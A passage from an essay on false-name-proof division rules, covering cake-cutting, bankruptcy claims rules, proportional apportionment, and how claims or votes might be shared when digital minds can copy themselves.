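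The coin rule matches Mechanism 1 in the worst case but can be far worse in others. If three people want three different thirds of the cake, Mechanism 1 gives each of them everything they want, while the coin rule gives each of them a quarter of what they want on average. With ten participants, the coin rule leaves everyone with nothing 98% of the time, even if their wishes never conflict.

### Ways to withhold less

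Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call this approach "pie shrinking with crowding", and their model also covers names that cost something. Suppose that every name after the first costs a fraction c of the whole cake. Two shares among n + 1 names may then exceed one share among n names by up to c, because the cost of the extra name cancels the gain. If c is 1%, a rule can hand out about 12% of the cake to ten claimants, compared with 2% if names cost nothing, and it can hand out the whole cake to a hundred claimants. As the number of claimants grows, the share such a rule can give each of them falls towards c, until there are enough claimants to use up the whole cake.

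Another option is to divide everything per head and let the principals compete. In Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's equilibrium, if names are cheap, n principals together spend a fraction (n − 1)/n of the resource's value on them, leaving a net value of 1/n, compared with n/2^(n − 1) under withholding. Withholding is clearly better with three principals, at 3/4 against 1/3, and still slightly better with six, but with seven or more, competition wastes less.

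The principals can share almost the full reward if they know how many of them there are. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe rules under which participants put up stakes and split a pot in proportion to them, so dividing a stake among several names changes nothing. The pot grows with the total stake up to a limit and shrinks sharply beyond it. Participants who know their number keep the total near the limit, but if they underestimate their number, they may stake too much and destroy the pot. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also find a smooth version in which each participant's best stake doesn't depend on what the others do, but it hands out only n/e^(n − 1) of the reward among n participants. For three participants, that is 41%, compared with 75% under Mechanism 1.

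Payments can also avoid waste, but they mostly rule out equal shares. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that must always hand out a single good in full. It proves that such a rule must be a second-price auction if it is symmetric, strategy-proof and safe against extra names, and never charges those who place no value on the good. Suppose the rule gave the highest bidder only part of the good, however many lower bids there were. The highest bidder could then add a low bid and collect about 1/n of the rest at a profit, where n is the number of bids, and could keep adding more. The total gain would be proportional to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, while the good has only a finite value. With many bidders, the highest must therefore get almost all of the good, and the rest of the proof extends this to small numbers of bidders.

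Pan and colleagues show that more rules qualify if bidders only have to expect that extra names won't pay off when everyone else is honest. They describe a lottery whose ticket price rises with the number of bids. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the price is 0.9 with ten bids and about 0.91 with eleven. If at least two bids reach the price, one of those bidders wins at random and pays it. Otherwise there is a second-price auction. With ten honest bidders, the lottery takes place about a quarter of the time. But the protection depends on bidders having correct beliefs about each other, and the lottery excludes anyone who cannot afford the ticket. It is also unclear what participants could use as payment when the resource being divided is nearly everything there is.

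Extra names can be harder to deter when they belong to agents who make their own decisions. In an example from Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. A firm gains nothing by selling the same output under several names. But if it can commit to setting up subsidiaries that each maximise their own profit, its rivals face more competitors and produce less. Against ten rivals, the firm does best as eleven subsidiaries, which together earn more than three times what it would earn alone. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that, under certain conditions on payoffs and costs, a game can remove the incentive to split only if its total equilibrium payoff shrinks roughly as n/2^n, where n is the number of players.

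### When only one name may collect

Tsuruta and colleagues can avoid all waste by assuming that a principal may enter many names but collect under only one. This seems reasonable for a shared computer if users have to confirm their time slots in person. A rule is weakly false-name-proof if an honest participant gets at least as much as the best single share they could get by entering several names.

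Their Mechanism 2 splits each interval equally among its claimants. In the computer example, A gets five hours, B two and C three, and the computer is never idle. The rule is proportional, envy-free and Pareto-efficient. It is also weakly false-name-proof, because adding claimants only shrinks each individual share.

Todo notes that two standard methods of assigning students to schools are false-name-proof in this weaker sense. The assumption suits school assignment because a student who applies under three names can still attend only one school.

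It does not fit representatives who share a value system. Suppose ten researchers want the computer for the same project, while one rival wants it for something else. Each collects a share in person, and a passport check would confirm that all eleven are different people. The project gets 10/11 of the time, although a single researcher would have won it only 1/2. Mechanism 2 still passes the weaker test, because the best single share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/11. A ban on transfers would not help either, since each researcher already uses the time as the other nine want.

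The weaker notion would protect the rival only if the organiser limited each project to one collection. But an organiser who knew which researchers shared a project could have counted them as one participant from the start.

Envy-freeness has the same weakness. No researcher envies another's 1/11, but the rival would gladly exchange one share for the project's ten. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, proves a similar result: in a market where participants trade bundles of goods, a division that is fair between names can be unfair between the principals who own them. Nag also shows that, under some regularity conditions, the gain from coordinating several names disappears in a large market if every principal's fraction of the names shrinks towards zero, but it can persist if one principal keeps a fixed fraction. A principal who can easily copy representatives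 could keep its fraction constant by adding copies as the market grows.

Another relaxation allows extra names if they do not reduce total welfare. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) applies this idea to sharing the cost of a facility that can turn people away. Full protection against extra names raises the worst-case social cost for ten participants from about 2.9 to 5.5, whereas the Shapley rule rewards extra names without reducing total welfare. This welfare condition is a poor test for a division among rivals with identical tastes. Equal division per head would always pass, because the total value stays the same however much of the cake one principal takes from the others.

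### Leaving most of the universe unallocated

Suppose that ten claimants want all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, and value them equally. Mechanism 1 would give each claimant about 39 million galaxies and leave about 19.6 billion unallocated. With 35 claimants, each would get about one galaxy, and with 36, about half of one. If the rule counted every living person, nobody would get anything of use. Requiring resources to create each name would hardly help. Even if making a representative used up a whole galaxy, the limit on each share would still fall to little more than one galaxy.

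The loss would be smaller if the claimants wanted different things. If one claimant wanted only nearby galaxies and another wanted only distant ones, both could have everything they wanted. But almost any galaxy would serve most goals that need matter and energy, so the claims would probably overlap nearly everywhere.

Withholding also penalises groups who entered several names for honest reasons. If ten people with the same goals face one opponent, the ten together get about 1% of the resource, whereas a single delegate would get them half. Ten rivals could also send one joint delegate, who would receive everything, and split it equally. But a rival who left this agreement and claimed separately would get half instead of a tenth. The next to leave would get a quarter instead of an eighteenth, and members would keep gaining by leaving until only two remained in the group. Without a binding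 agreement, the rivals are likely to end up with almost nothing, while people with the same goals have no such reason to leave.

Even then, the claimants would have to leave the remaining galaxies alone. Suppose A enters two names and B enters one. Each name gets a quarter, and the last quarter goes to nobody. If they later divide that quarter equally among the names, each name ends up with 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and A has 2/3, the same share A would have gained by adding a false name under equal division. Everyone would be better off dividing the unallocated part later, so the rule protects B only if something stops them. Reserving that part for future generations would not be enough if the same principals could enter extra names in the later division.

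The proof that extra names never help also assumes that participants care only about what their own names receive. Some value systems might prefer untouched galaxies to galaxies that others have settled. If A wants to leave as much of the universe as possible untouched, it benefits from the galaxies it receives and from those that nobody receives. With one name each, B would get half of the universe to settle. If A entered ten names, B would get only 1/1,024, and the rest would stay untouched.

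## Dividing in proportion to fixed claims

The rules in the previous section withhold most of the cake because each new name creates a new entitlement. Suppose instead that entitlements are fixed before anyone enters a name, and that a principal can spread its entitlement over several names but cannot add to it. Economists call this the claims problem or the bankruptcy problem, since it arises whenever a failed firm cannot pay all its debts. The usual remedy is to pay every creditor the same fraction of what they are owed, which is also the only rule under which nobody can gain by splitting a debt or combining several.

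### Three ways to share a shortfall

A *claim* is a fixed amount of entitlement that claimants can split or merge but cannot increase by adding representatives. A claims problem consists of an estate E and a list of claims whose total C is at least E. A rule gives each claimant an award, and the awards add up to E. The estate is a single divisible good, such as money, so claimants have no differing tastes to misreport.

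Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, describe three common rules. For a claimant with a claim of c:

- The proportional rule, which is the most widely used in practice, awards c × E/C.
- Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. The award is min(c, a), with a chosen so that the awards use up the estate. The rule goes back to the writings of Maimonides.
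- Constrained equal losses subtracts the same amount from every claim, except that no award falls below zero. The award is max(0, c − b), with b chosen in the same way.

Suppose the estate is 60 and the claims are 30 and 90. Equal awards gives each claimant 30. But if the larger claimant splits the 90 into three claims of 30, each of the four claims gets 15, and the larger claimant collects 45.

Equal losses has the opposite weakness, because claimants can gain by merging. Suppose the estate is again 60 and the claims are 30, 30 and 60. The claims exceed the estate by 60, so each claimant loses 20, and the two smaller claimants get 10 each. If those two merge, there are two claims of 60, each loses 30, and the merged claimant gets 30 instead of the combined 20 they got separately.

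| Rule | Claim of 90 against 30 | Same claim split in three | Two claims of 30 against 60 | Same claims merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 45 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal awards | 30 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Equal losses | 60 | 45 | 20 | 30 |

The proportional rule awards 50% of every claim in both examples, and splitting or merging claims doesn't change their total. Under equal awards, a claimant who splits a claim of 90 into k equal parts receives 60k/(k + 1), as in division per head, except that nobody can receive more than their claim, however many names they use.

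The Talmud contains a compromise between the two egalitarian rules. It works like equal awards when the estate is less than half the total claims and like equal losses when it is more. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, shows that this compromise has the weaknesses of both. If the claims are 100, 200, 300 and 400 and the estate is 400, the largest claimant gets 125, but would get 175 by splitting the claim in half. If the estate is 700, the two smallest claimants get about 167 together, but would get 200 by merging their claims.

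### Only the proportional rule resists both

De Frutos calls a rule non-manipulable if no group can gain by merging its claims and no claimant can gain by splitting one. She proves that the proportional rule is the only non-manipulable rule that covers every finite group of claimants, pays out the whole estate and never makes a negative award. The theorem assumes that a claimant who splits a claim can use any unused name. The full-payment condition is essential because a rule that gave nobody anything would also be non-manipulable. Barry O'Neill proved a similar theorem in 1982, but he also required equal treatment of equal claims and some continuity, which de Frutos shows to be unnecessary.

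The proof works as follows for an estate of 60 and claims that total 120. If one claimant has a claim of 30, their award cannot depend on how the others divide the remaining 90 in claims among themselves. Otherwise the others' total award would depend on it too, and they could gain by merging or splitting their claims.

Equal claims must also be worth the same under any name. Suppose that either Ann or Ben holds a claim of 30 against a single opponent with 90. Ann could split her claim into 15 in her own name and 15 in Ben's, and Ben could split his the same way between himself and Ann. Both splits produce the same list of claims, so they bring the same total. Since nobody may gain by splitting a claim or merging it back, the two original claims must be worth the same.

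If the opponent splits its claim of 90 into three claims of 30, four equal claims share the estate, so each gets 15. By the same argument, any claimant with a fraction s/t of the total claims gets exactly s/t of the estate. De Frutos extends this to irrational fractions by bounding them between rational ones, using the fact that a larger claim never gets less than a smaller one.

The main step needs only splits into identical claims. In *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) allow claimants to merge or split only if they are, or become, identical. The proportional rule is still the only non-manipulable rule, provided that either a larger claim never reduces its holder's award or awards change continuously with the claims. In a working paper on the same result, Calleja et al. (2022) need neither condition if all claims are positive rational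 numbers. A designer who wanted to prevent manipulation only by identical claimants would therefore choose the same rule as one who wanted to prevent it through any split or merger.

### Guarding against splitting alone

Sometimes only one of the two manipulations is possible. De Frutos gives the example of income tax, where a married couple may be able to file jointly but a single taxpayer cannot file as two people. More rules qualify when they only have to prevent one kind of manipulation.

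Peyton Young showed in 1987 that every rule that treats equal claims equally, varies continuously and is consistent follows a schedule h(λ, c), which gives the award on a claim of c once λ has been set to use up the estate. Consistency means that if some claimants leave with their awards, applying the rule again to those who remain changes nothing. De Frutos proves that claimants never gain by splitting their claims if the schedule is convex in c, so that each additional unit of claim brings at least as much as the one before. They never gain by merging claims if the schedule is concave. The schedule is convex for equal losses, concave for equal awards, and linear, and therefore both, for the proportional rule.

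Under the same three assumptions, Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, shows that a rule is safe against splitting a claim in two if and only if its schedule is superadditive, meaning that a combined claim earns at least as much as its parts would earn separately. For merging, the inequality is reversed. De Frutos's converse, that a rule safe against splitting must have a convex schedule, is therefore too strong.

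A superadditive schedule need not be convex. For example, a schedule could pay nothing on the first 10 units of a claim, pay the next 5 in full, pay nothing on the 5 after that, and pay everything above 20 in full. A claim of 30 would receive 15, but two claims of 15 would receive only 5 each, because each loses its first 10 units. Splitting a claim never increases the total payment under this schedule, even though it is not convex: payments rise between 10 and 15, then stay flat until 20. The schedule becomes a complete rule if these payments are scaled down for smaller estates and raised towards full payment for larger ones.

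*Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* (Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar, 2025) shows that equal awards is the only consistent rule that resists merging and satisfies contraction independence. Contraction independence means that if claims shrink but everyone's old award still fits within their new claim, the awards stay the same. A mirror-image theorem singles out equal losses by its resistance to splitting.

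Equal awards also deals well with exaggeration. *What Happens When Some Agents Over-Demand in Claims Problems* (Yin et al., 2025) characterises it partly by the requirement that no award changes when a claimant who is not fully paid demands more. In the first example, the larger claimant could raise the claim from 90 to 900 and would still get 30. Although the proportional rule removes the reward for splitting a claim, it greatly rewards inflating one. The same lie would raise the award from 45 to about 58.

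### Names without entitlements

Division per head is a claims rule in which every name has a claim of 1, while under fixed claims a principal's extra names must share the claim the principal already had. De Frutos derives from non-manipulability that a claim of zero must get nothing, since otherwise a claimant could add names with zero claims and collect on them.

This does not contradict the theorem of Tsuruta and colleagues that no proportional cake-cutting rule is false-name-proof, because a rule based on claims does not guarantee each name 1/n of the estate. A name with 1% of the claims gets 1% of the estate, even if there is only one other name. In return, the rule can allocate the whole estate. Ten principals with equal claims to the 20 billion reachable galaxies would get two billion each, compared with about 39 million under Mechanism 1.

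Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, study a related manipulation that requires no new names. Suppose three creditors have claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6. Equal awards gives them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of claim to the first, all three get 2, so the first two together collect 4 instead of 3.5 and can share the gain. A rule is reallocation-proof if no group can change its total award by transferring claims among its members.

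Equal division per head passes this test, because it ignores claims and the list of names is fixed. Ju and colleagues prove that, with three or more claimants and a mild condition that keeps awards from varying without bound, every reallocation-proof rule that distributes the whole estate works in two steps. It first gives each name an amount that does not depend on that name's claim, then divides the rest in proportion to claims. If names with zero claims must get nothing and awards cannot be negative, only the proportional rule remains. Ruling out gains from transfers between two claimants is enough to get this result.

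The two-step form can be used to calculate how much A could gain from false names if every name received a minimum share. Suppose a rule divides a tenth of the resource equally among names and the rest by claims, and A and B each hold half of the claims. If A adds eight names with no claims, it gets 45% of the resource for its claims and nine-tenths of the part divided among names, for a total of 54%, up from 50%. However many names A adds, it can never gain more than 5 percentage points. A designer who wanted to give everyone a minimum share could use this calculation to decide how large a share to risk.

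Reallocation-proofness also limits what a principal can gain from hired delegates. Under the proportional rule, the Nebraska rancher could buy the old soldiers' claims, but he would get only the share that already belonged to them. Nobody has to work out who is acting for whom, because a group's total share depends only on its total claims.

Some people may also want this last property for reasons of fairness. Ju and colleagues consider the requirement that two groups with equal total claims receive equal total awards. Under this requirement, ten researchers whose claims add up to 50 would get as much computer time as one rival with a claim of 50. If there are at least six potential claimants, the proportional rule is the only rule that meets this requirement, satisfies consistency, pays out the whole estate, gives nothing to empty claims, and never makes a negative award or one that exceeds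 the claim.

These theorems do not cover a resource whose parts appeal to different people. For that case, one can combine fixed claims with the random rule of Chen and colleagues. If the claims are 30 and 90, the combined rule cuts the cake into four pieces that every participant values at exactly a quarter of the whole, then gives one at random to the smaller claimant and the other three to the larger. Each claimant's average share equals their fraction of the claims, whatever names and valuations they report. However, the rule assigns pieces without regard to tastes, so someone who wants only the cherry may not get it.

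### Seats and other indivisible shares

Awards that must be whole numbers cannot always be exactly proportional. For example, three equal claims to a single seat cannot receive equal awards unless the seat stays empty. A lottery that gives each claimant a chance equal to their fraction of the claims is proportional on average, and splitting a claim does not change its total chance. Legislatures usually round instead, and depending on the method, rounding can reward mergers or schisms, in which one group divides into several that count separately.

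Balinski and Young (1977), in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*, study rounding methods that treat votes as claims. A divisor method hands out seats one at a time, each to the party whose votes divided by d(a) are highest, where a is the number of seats the party already has. Jefferson's method, or d'Hondt's, uses d(a) = a + 1, and Webster's uses d(a) = a + ½. The method of smallest divisors, or Adams's, uses d(a) = a, so every party gets one seat before any party gets a second.

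Suppose one party has 62 votes, its opponents have 38, and there are three seats. The opponents' total depends on whether they run together or as two parties with 19 votes each:

| Method | Seats for one party with 38 votes | Seats for two parties with 19 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 1 | 0 |
| Webster | 1 | 1 |
| Adams | 1 | 2 |

Balinski and Young prove that Jefferson's is the only divisor method that never penalises a merger and always gives a party at least its exact proportional share rounded down. Adams's is the only one that never penalises a split and never gives a party more than its exact share rounded up. They favour encouraging mergers because, they argue, this promotes political stability. Jefferson's method also makes false names pointless, since a party never gains a seat by splitting. But small parties with different aims may have to combine to get any seats.

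Parties gain little by merging. *Asymptotic bias of some election methods* calculates that, under Jefferson's method, two small parties that present a joint list gain on average at most half a seat in total, and large parties gain less.

 

*Asymptotic bias of some election methods* (2011) also shows that under Adams's method, parties never gain by merging and may gain by splitting. A single split changes the total by at most one seat, but a party can split repeatedly. *Sequential Apportionment from Stationary Divisor Methods* (2025) proves that Adams's method is equivalent to giving every party one seat and then distributing the rest by Jefferson's method. With ten seats, the opponents with 38 votes would win four as a single party. As nine parties they would win nine, because each of the ten names on the ballot would get one seat. Extra names are rewarded again because each name is guaranteed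 a first seat.

Rounding would matter little in dividing 20 billion galaxies, unless many of the claims were worth only a galaxy or so.

### Where the claims come from

All of these theorems take the claims as given. In a bankruptcy, contracts and accounts largely settle who is owed what. If claimants could state their own claims, the advantage over division per head would disappear. Zumer and colleagues report a 2012 result by Ashlagi and coauthors for claimants who may each claim any amount up to a common limit. Suppose the rule pays out the whole estate, treats equal claims equally and never gives a larger claim less than a smaller one. In every equilibrium without randomisation, each claimant gets an equal share of the estate, or the limit if that is lower, so a principal with nine names would again get nine shares.

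Courts discourage false claims by demanding evidence and punishing fraud, but honest claimants must then pay for evidence too. Zumer and colleagues show that the proportional rule guarantees honest reports only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each false unit costs at least as much as a unit of the estate. Suppose the estate is 60 and the claims are 60 and 10. Proving the last unit of the larger claim raises its award by only about 0.12, so its holder would leave that unit out if proving it cost 0.15.

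The rule that tolerates the widest range of costs belongs to the same family as the Talmud's compromise, but it lets claimants gain by merging. With an estate of 60 and claims of 30, 30 and 60, the two smaller claimants get a total of 20 if they stay separate and 30 if they merge, the same as under equal losses.

No contracts or accounts establish who is owed the reachable universe, and the proportional rule is compatible with any initial distribution of claims, even one in which a single principal holds 99% of them. An authority could issue one claim to every representative who exists on a certain date. But if the date were known in advance, a principal who had made nine representatives by then, against a rival's one, would hold 90% of the claims from then on. A date in the past would remove the incentive to make more, but anyone who came into existence after it would have no claim unless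 they inherited part of someone else's, and some of these people might be copies who are persons in their own right.

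## Copies who are persons

The theory so far assumes that extra names have no separate person behind them. A copied mind with interests of its own is a real person, so checking for personhood would not screen it out.

Personhood credentials are less useful when copies are persons. An issuer gives each person one of these digital certificates, which lets the holder prove online that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. They work against bots and duplicate accounts. But an issuer that recognised every mind with moral status would have to certify every copy, so a principal with a thousand copies would have a thousand valid credentials. Requiring a human body would prevent this, but it would exclude all digital minds, including any who are persons.

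### What fast copying does to equal rights

Shulman and Bostrom argue that fast copying would bring three widely accepted principles into conflict: equal access to state benefits, political equality and the freedom to reproduce. Humans can live with all three because they reproduce slowly. If the work of digital minds paid for more hardware, their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries.

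Their main example is a universal basic income, which a government might introduce if AI put most people out of work. Suppose the fund can keep 2,000 humans alive and has only 1,000 to support, so each gets twice what they need. Then one digital mind with the same right to a stipend starts copying itself, and the number of copies doubles every day. After ten days there are 1,024 of them, and an equal stipend no longer keeps a human alive.

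*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, replies that non-discrimination does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. A state could likewise pay humans more than digital minds because humans cost more to keep alive.

That is a fair point, but it only delays the problem. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical figures, the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, so a digital mind needs 1/120 as much. If the fund pays everyone what they need, the 1,000 humans take half of it and the other half supports 120,000 digital minds. If the number of digital minds doubles daily, it passes 120,000 after 17 days. From then on, a fund that tried to support as much life as possible would spend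 everything on digital minds. The commentary also notes that the paper gives little evidence for such a difference in energy needs, and without one, the limit is reached about a week sooner.

Voting raises the same problem, because a large enough majority of digital minds could vote itself control of both transfer payments and property law. Once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, anyone who can afford the hardware can buy an election unless the law prevents it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively concludes that society must then either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

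Shulman and Bostrom suggest using the same technique as one safeguard, by creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold an arrangement that protects humans. Under a head count, this would protect humans only until somebody created a larger group with other aims.

They also expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would amend their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible amendment would make creators share their own voting power with their copies.

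### A claim that copies divide

Extended from votes to resources, this suggestion becomes a proposal for conserved claims. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Each person receives one claim, once.
2. Before the copying there was one mind with one claim, and the original and the copy both continue that mind.
3. Nobody else chose to make the copy, so its existence should not reduce anyone else's claim.
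4. The original and the copy should therefore divide the existing claim between them.

Two versions from internet forums differ mainly in how they issue the claims. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley (2023) discusses uploads, or digital emulations of human brains, and would count the original biological individual once. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload inherits that person's vote and rights, and any later copies split them. If the brain survives, its owner has to share them with the upload. One participant in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion started by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would begin with today's voters and divide a vote whenever its holder makes a copy. If copies start out with the original's political opinions, the balance of power then changes only when somebody changes their mind.

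Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* gives some support to the idea that both copies continue the same mind. We hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two recent copies may resemble each other more closely than a person resembles their younger self. Bostrom and Shulman infer that related copies might share rights and responsibilities, for example in a common reputation or in intellectual property. If the copies share their predecessor's debts, it seems natural for them to share its assets too.

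The idea that copying should not reduce other people's shares appears in a debate about children. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, ask what follows if people own themselves and have equal rights to natural resources. In their example, A and B share resources worth 60, so each has a right to 30. If A uses up 20, A cannot demand an equal split of the remaining 40, because the right is only to an equal initial share. A also cannot demand a new division after deliberately creating a third adult, so B still has a right to 30. If the third person had appeared through natural forces, each of the three would get 20.

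Steiner and Vallentyne do not conclude that A and the newcomer should split A's share, however. They hold that the newcomer has the same right to 30 as anyone else, so A must hand over everything. If a creator cannot cover the full amount, the duty to provide the rest falls on everybody else. They don't work out a case with two newcomers, but suppose that B and the newcomers would then end up with equal amounts. The three rules compare as follows:

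| Rule | A makes one copy | A makes two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division per head | A 20, copy 20, B 20 | A 15, each copy 15, B 15 |
| Copies divide A's claim | A 15, copy 15, B 30 | A 10, each copy 10, B 30 |
| A provides full claims, others cover any shortfall | A 0, copy 30, B 30 | A 0, each copy 20, B 20 |

If a creator forfeits its share to make copies, one copy leaves B's share unchanged, but a second reduces it by a third. A selfish principal would make no copies, since it would be left with nothing. But A might have what Bostrom and Shulman call non-indexical goals, which do not refer to A itself, such as preserving wilderness. Two copies would then pursue the same goals with 40 units instead of 30, and k copies would have 60k/(k + 1), just as with false names.

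If copies divide the claim instead, A and its copies always have 30 in total. De Frutos's theorem on the proportional rule implies that they also cannot gain by rearranging the claim among themselves. A principal with non-indexical goals gains nothing by copying itself, and a selfish one loses because each copy has less to use for itself.

### What copies should not have to divide

Dearnaley would have copies split one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. This goes further than the problem requires. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If they are right, hurting two copies is twice as bad as hurting one, and a rule that counted each copy as half would understate the harm.

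*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a hundred identical simulations that start in the same state and never influence each other. It is unclear whether the hundred versions of each person count separately. Most copies, however, receive different inputs and soon diverge. It is also hard to see what a hundredth of a right not to be tortured would be. A more defensible version of the proposal divides votes and shares of resources but gives every copy full protection from harm.

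### Where the rule strains

Suppose Ann makes one copy of herself, and the two live apart for a hundred years. By then they may have different friends, beliefs and goals, but each still has half a vote, while neighbours who never copied themselves have a whole one. The copy did not choose this arrangement, although it remembers being the person who did. That seems a good reason to hold the copy to the arrangement in the first year, but a weak one after a hundred years.

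Some participants in *Ideas wanted* would give copies full votes after a waiting period, much as children wait until they are 18. This would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging afterwards. But others point out that people could design copies that never diverge. A waiting period also doesn't limit the number of copies, since someone who makes a million copies today will have a million votes when the period ends. Requiring copies to prove that they have diverged would also be difficult. One participant thinks that copies could easily cheat a test that required a certain percentage of difference. If the government instead required differences that would make copies vote differently, it would come close to deciding the election itself. A country could still choose to give particular long-separated copies full votes, but promising this in advance would again give people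 a reason to make copies.

The difficulty is smaller when people divide a resource only once, because Ann and her copy can each take half of her share and do what they like with it.

A newly designed mind has no ancestor whose claim it could share. If it received a new claim, principals would design supporters from scratch or alter copies until they passed as new designs. If it received nothing, it would have no stake in a resource that everyone else had divided. Its maker could instead give it part of the maker's own claim, but it may be unclear who the maker is. Bostrom and Shulman hold both the original developer of an AI and whoever starts a particular instance responsible for considering its welfare. Suppose a company designs a mind and a customer starts a million instances of it. It seems more sensible for the customer to provide their claims, because the customer chose how many to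 start. If the company had to provide them, its customers could create supporters while reducing the company's share instead of their own.

Ordinary children are the most awkward case for a rule that never issues new claims. The participant in *Ideas wanted* who would divide votes among copies includes biological copies, and it is not obvious why the same reasoning should not apply to children. Suppose that couples in one community always have four children, couples in another always have two, and parents leave their votes to their children. After three generations, people in the first community have an eighth of a vote each and people in the second still have a whole one, which hardly anyone would call political equality.

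Dearnaley avoids this by giving every biological individual a claim, but that exemption needs a better justification than the fact that children are biological. Shulman and Bostrom's discussion suggests one. They argue that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict human reproduction as well. On this view, the important difference is that children take years to raise and may not vote as their parents hoped. A designed mind that was just as slow to make and as unpredictable could then have a new claim too. The difference is one of degree, since children's politics tend to resemble their parents', as participants in *Ideas wanted* note.

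*What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) gives another reason for everyone to share the cost of children. Parents may be fulfilling their whole generation's obligation to have and raise children, even when their child leaves others with less. But each person owes only a fair share of that obligation, so it would hardly justify making a million copies of oneself.

The rule cannot always take a copy's share from the original's claim, because some copies are made by force. Suppose a thief makes a thousand copies of Ann. If she has to share her claim equally with the copies, she keeps less than a thousandth of it, and a thief who controls the copies controls the rest. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the harms that digital minds might suffer and compare the piracy of such minds to kidnapping, so a rule that rewards the thief is unacceptable.

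Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that people who are cloned against their will have no special duties to the offspring, and that any such duties fall on those who voluntarily create them. By this reasoning, Ann keeps her whole claim and the copies divide the thief's. A participant in *Ideas wanted* similarly suggests that an illegal clone take over all its maker's property and rights. Another replies that a hundred clones would each get only a hundredth of the property, the vote and the guaranteed minimum income, which may be too little to live on.

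If the thief had no claim that could be taken, Steiner and Vallentyne's rule would require everyone else to provide for the copies. Ann could exploit this by finding someone without a claim and hiring them to "steal" her. Whoever administers the claims therefore has to find out who made each copy and whether the original agreed, much as the court in the Nebraska homestead case had to examine the rancher's dealings with the old soldiers.

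### Equal status and unequal shares

Shulman and Bostrom endorse two principles from a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The principle of substrate non-discrimination is that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination is that such beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

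Conserved claims seem to violate the second principle. If two minds are now exactly alike, but one has never made a copy and the other is one of a hundred copies, the first has a hundred times the claim of the second only because their histories differ. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* mainly argues that beings deserve the same moral consideration unless there is a relevant difference between them. It also concludes that humans would probably owe human-grade AIs more consideration than they owe human strangers, which makes it harder to justify giving such AIs less.

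Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. A hospital may give a scarce life-saving treatment to a younger patient because that patient has more to gain, and many people think parents may favour their own children. By the same reasoning, Bostrom and Shulman suggest, the law might give copies from illegal mass-replication less political power than similar minds of a different origin, to reduce the incentive to make such copies.

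This reply shows that the rule is compatible with the principle, but not that the rule is fair. The copies in that example have done nothing wrong, and they lose power because of what their maker did. Conserved claims would also apply to copies whose makers broke no law, a case the example doesn't cover. The better defence is that the original loses as much as the copy, so neither ranks below the other. Similarly, one of five siblings may inherit a fifth of an estate while an only child inherits all of one, and nobody infers that the sibling has a lower moral status. But each sibling still has a whole vote, so the comparison supports dividing resources better than it supports dividing votes. For votes, the defence has to rely on Shulman and Bostrom's argument that humans would accept the same limit if they could duplicate themselves.

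The principle of substrate non-discrimination protects less than its name suggests because, as the Arb Research commentary points out, it covers only beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. For that person, copies are again just names with no interests of their own, and the earlier theory applies unchanged.

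Whether a hundredth of a claim may be too little to live on depends on what the claim is for. If eight billion people had equal claims to the 20 billion reachable galaxies, each would have 2.5 galaxies. A million copies dividing one such claim would still have about 250,000 stars each, assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy. But a hundredth of a basic income could be too little to survive on. Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* warns that we have a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will harm someone who comes into existence tomorrow. A rule that left future copies unable to survive could be such a mechanism. However, guaranteeing each copy a minimum would mean paying per head, so somebody would have to limit the number of copies or pay for them in advance.

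### Permits and bonds

Shulman and Bostrom mention that a government could issue a limited number of reproductive permits or require creators to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs.

Permits limit the total number of minds, so resources can still cover a guaranteed minimum for each. If there are few enough new minds, they might even receive full claims. But the permits themselves must not reward copying. If every person, including every copy, could make one copy a year, the population would double annually and grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Copies would therefore have to share their original's permits as well.

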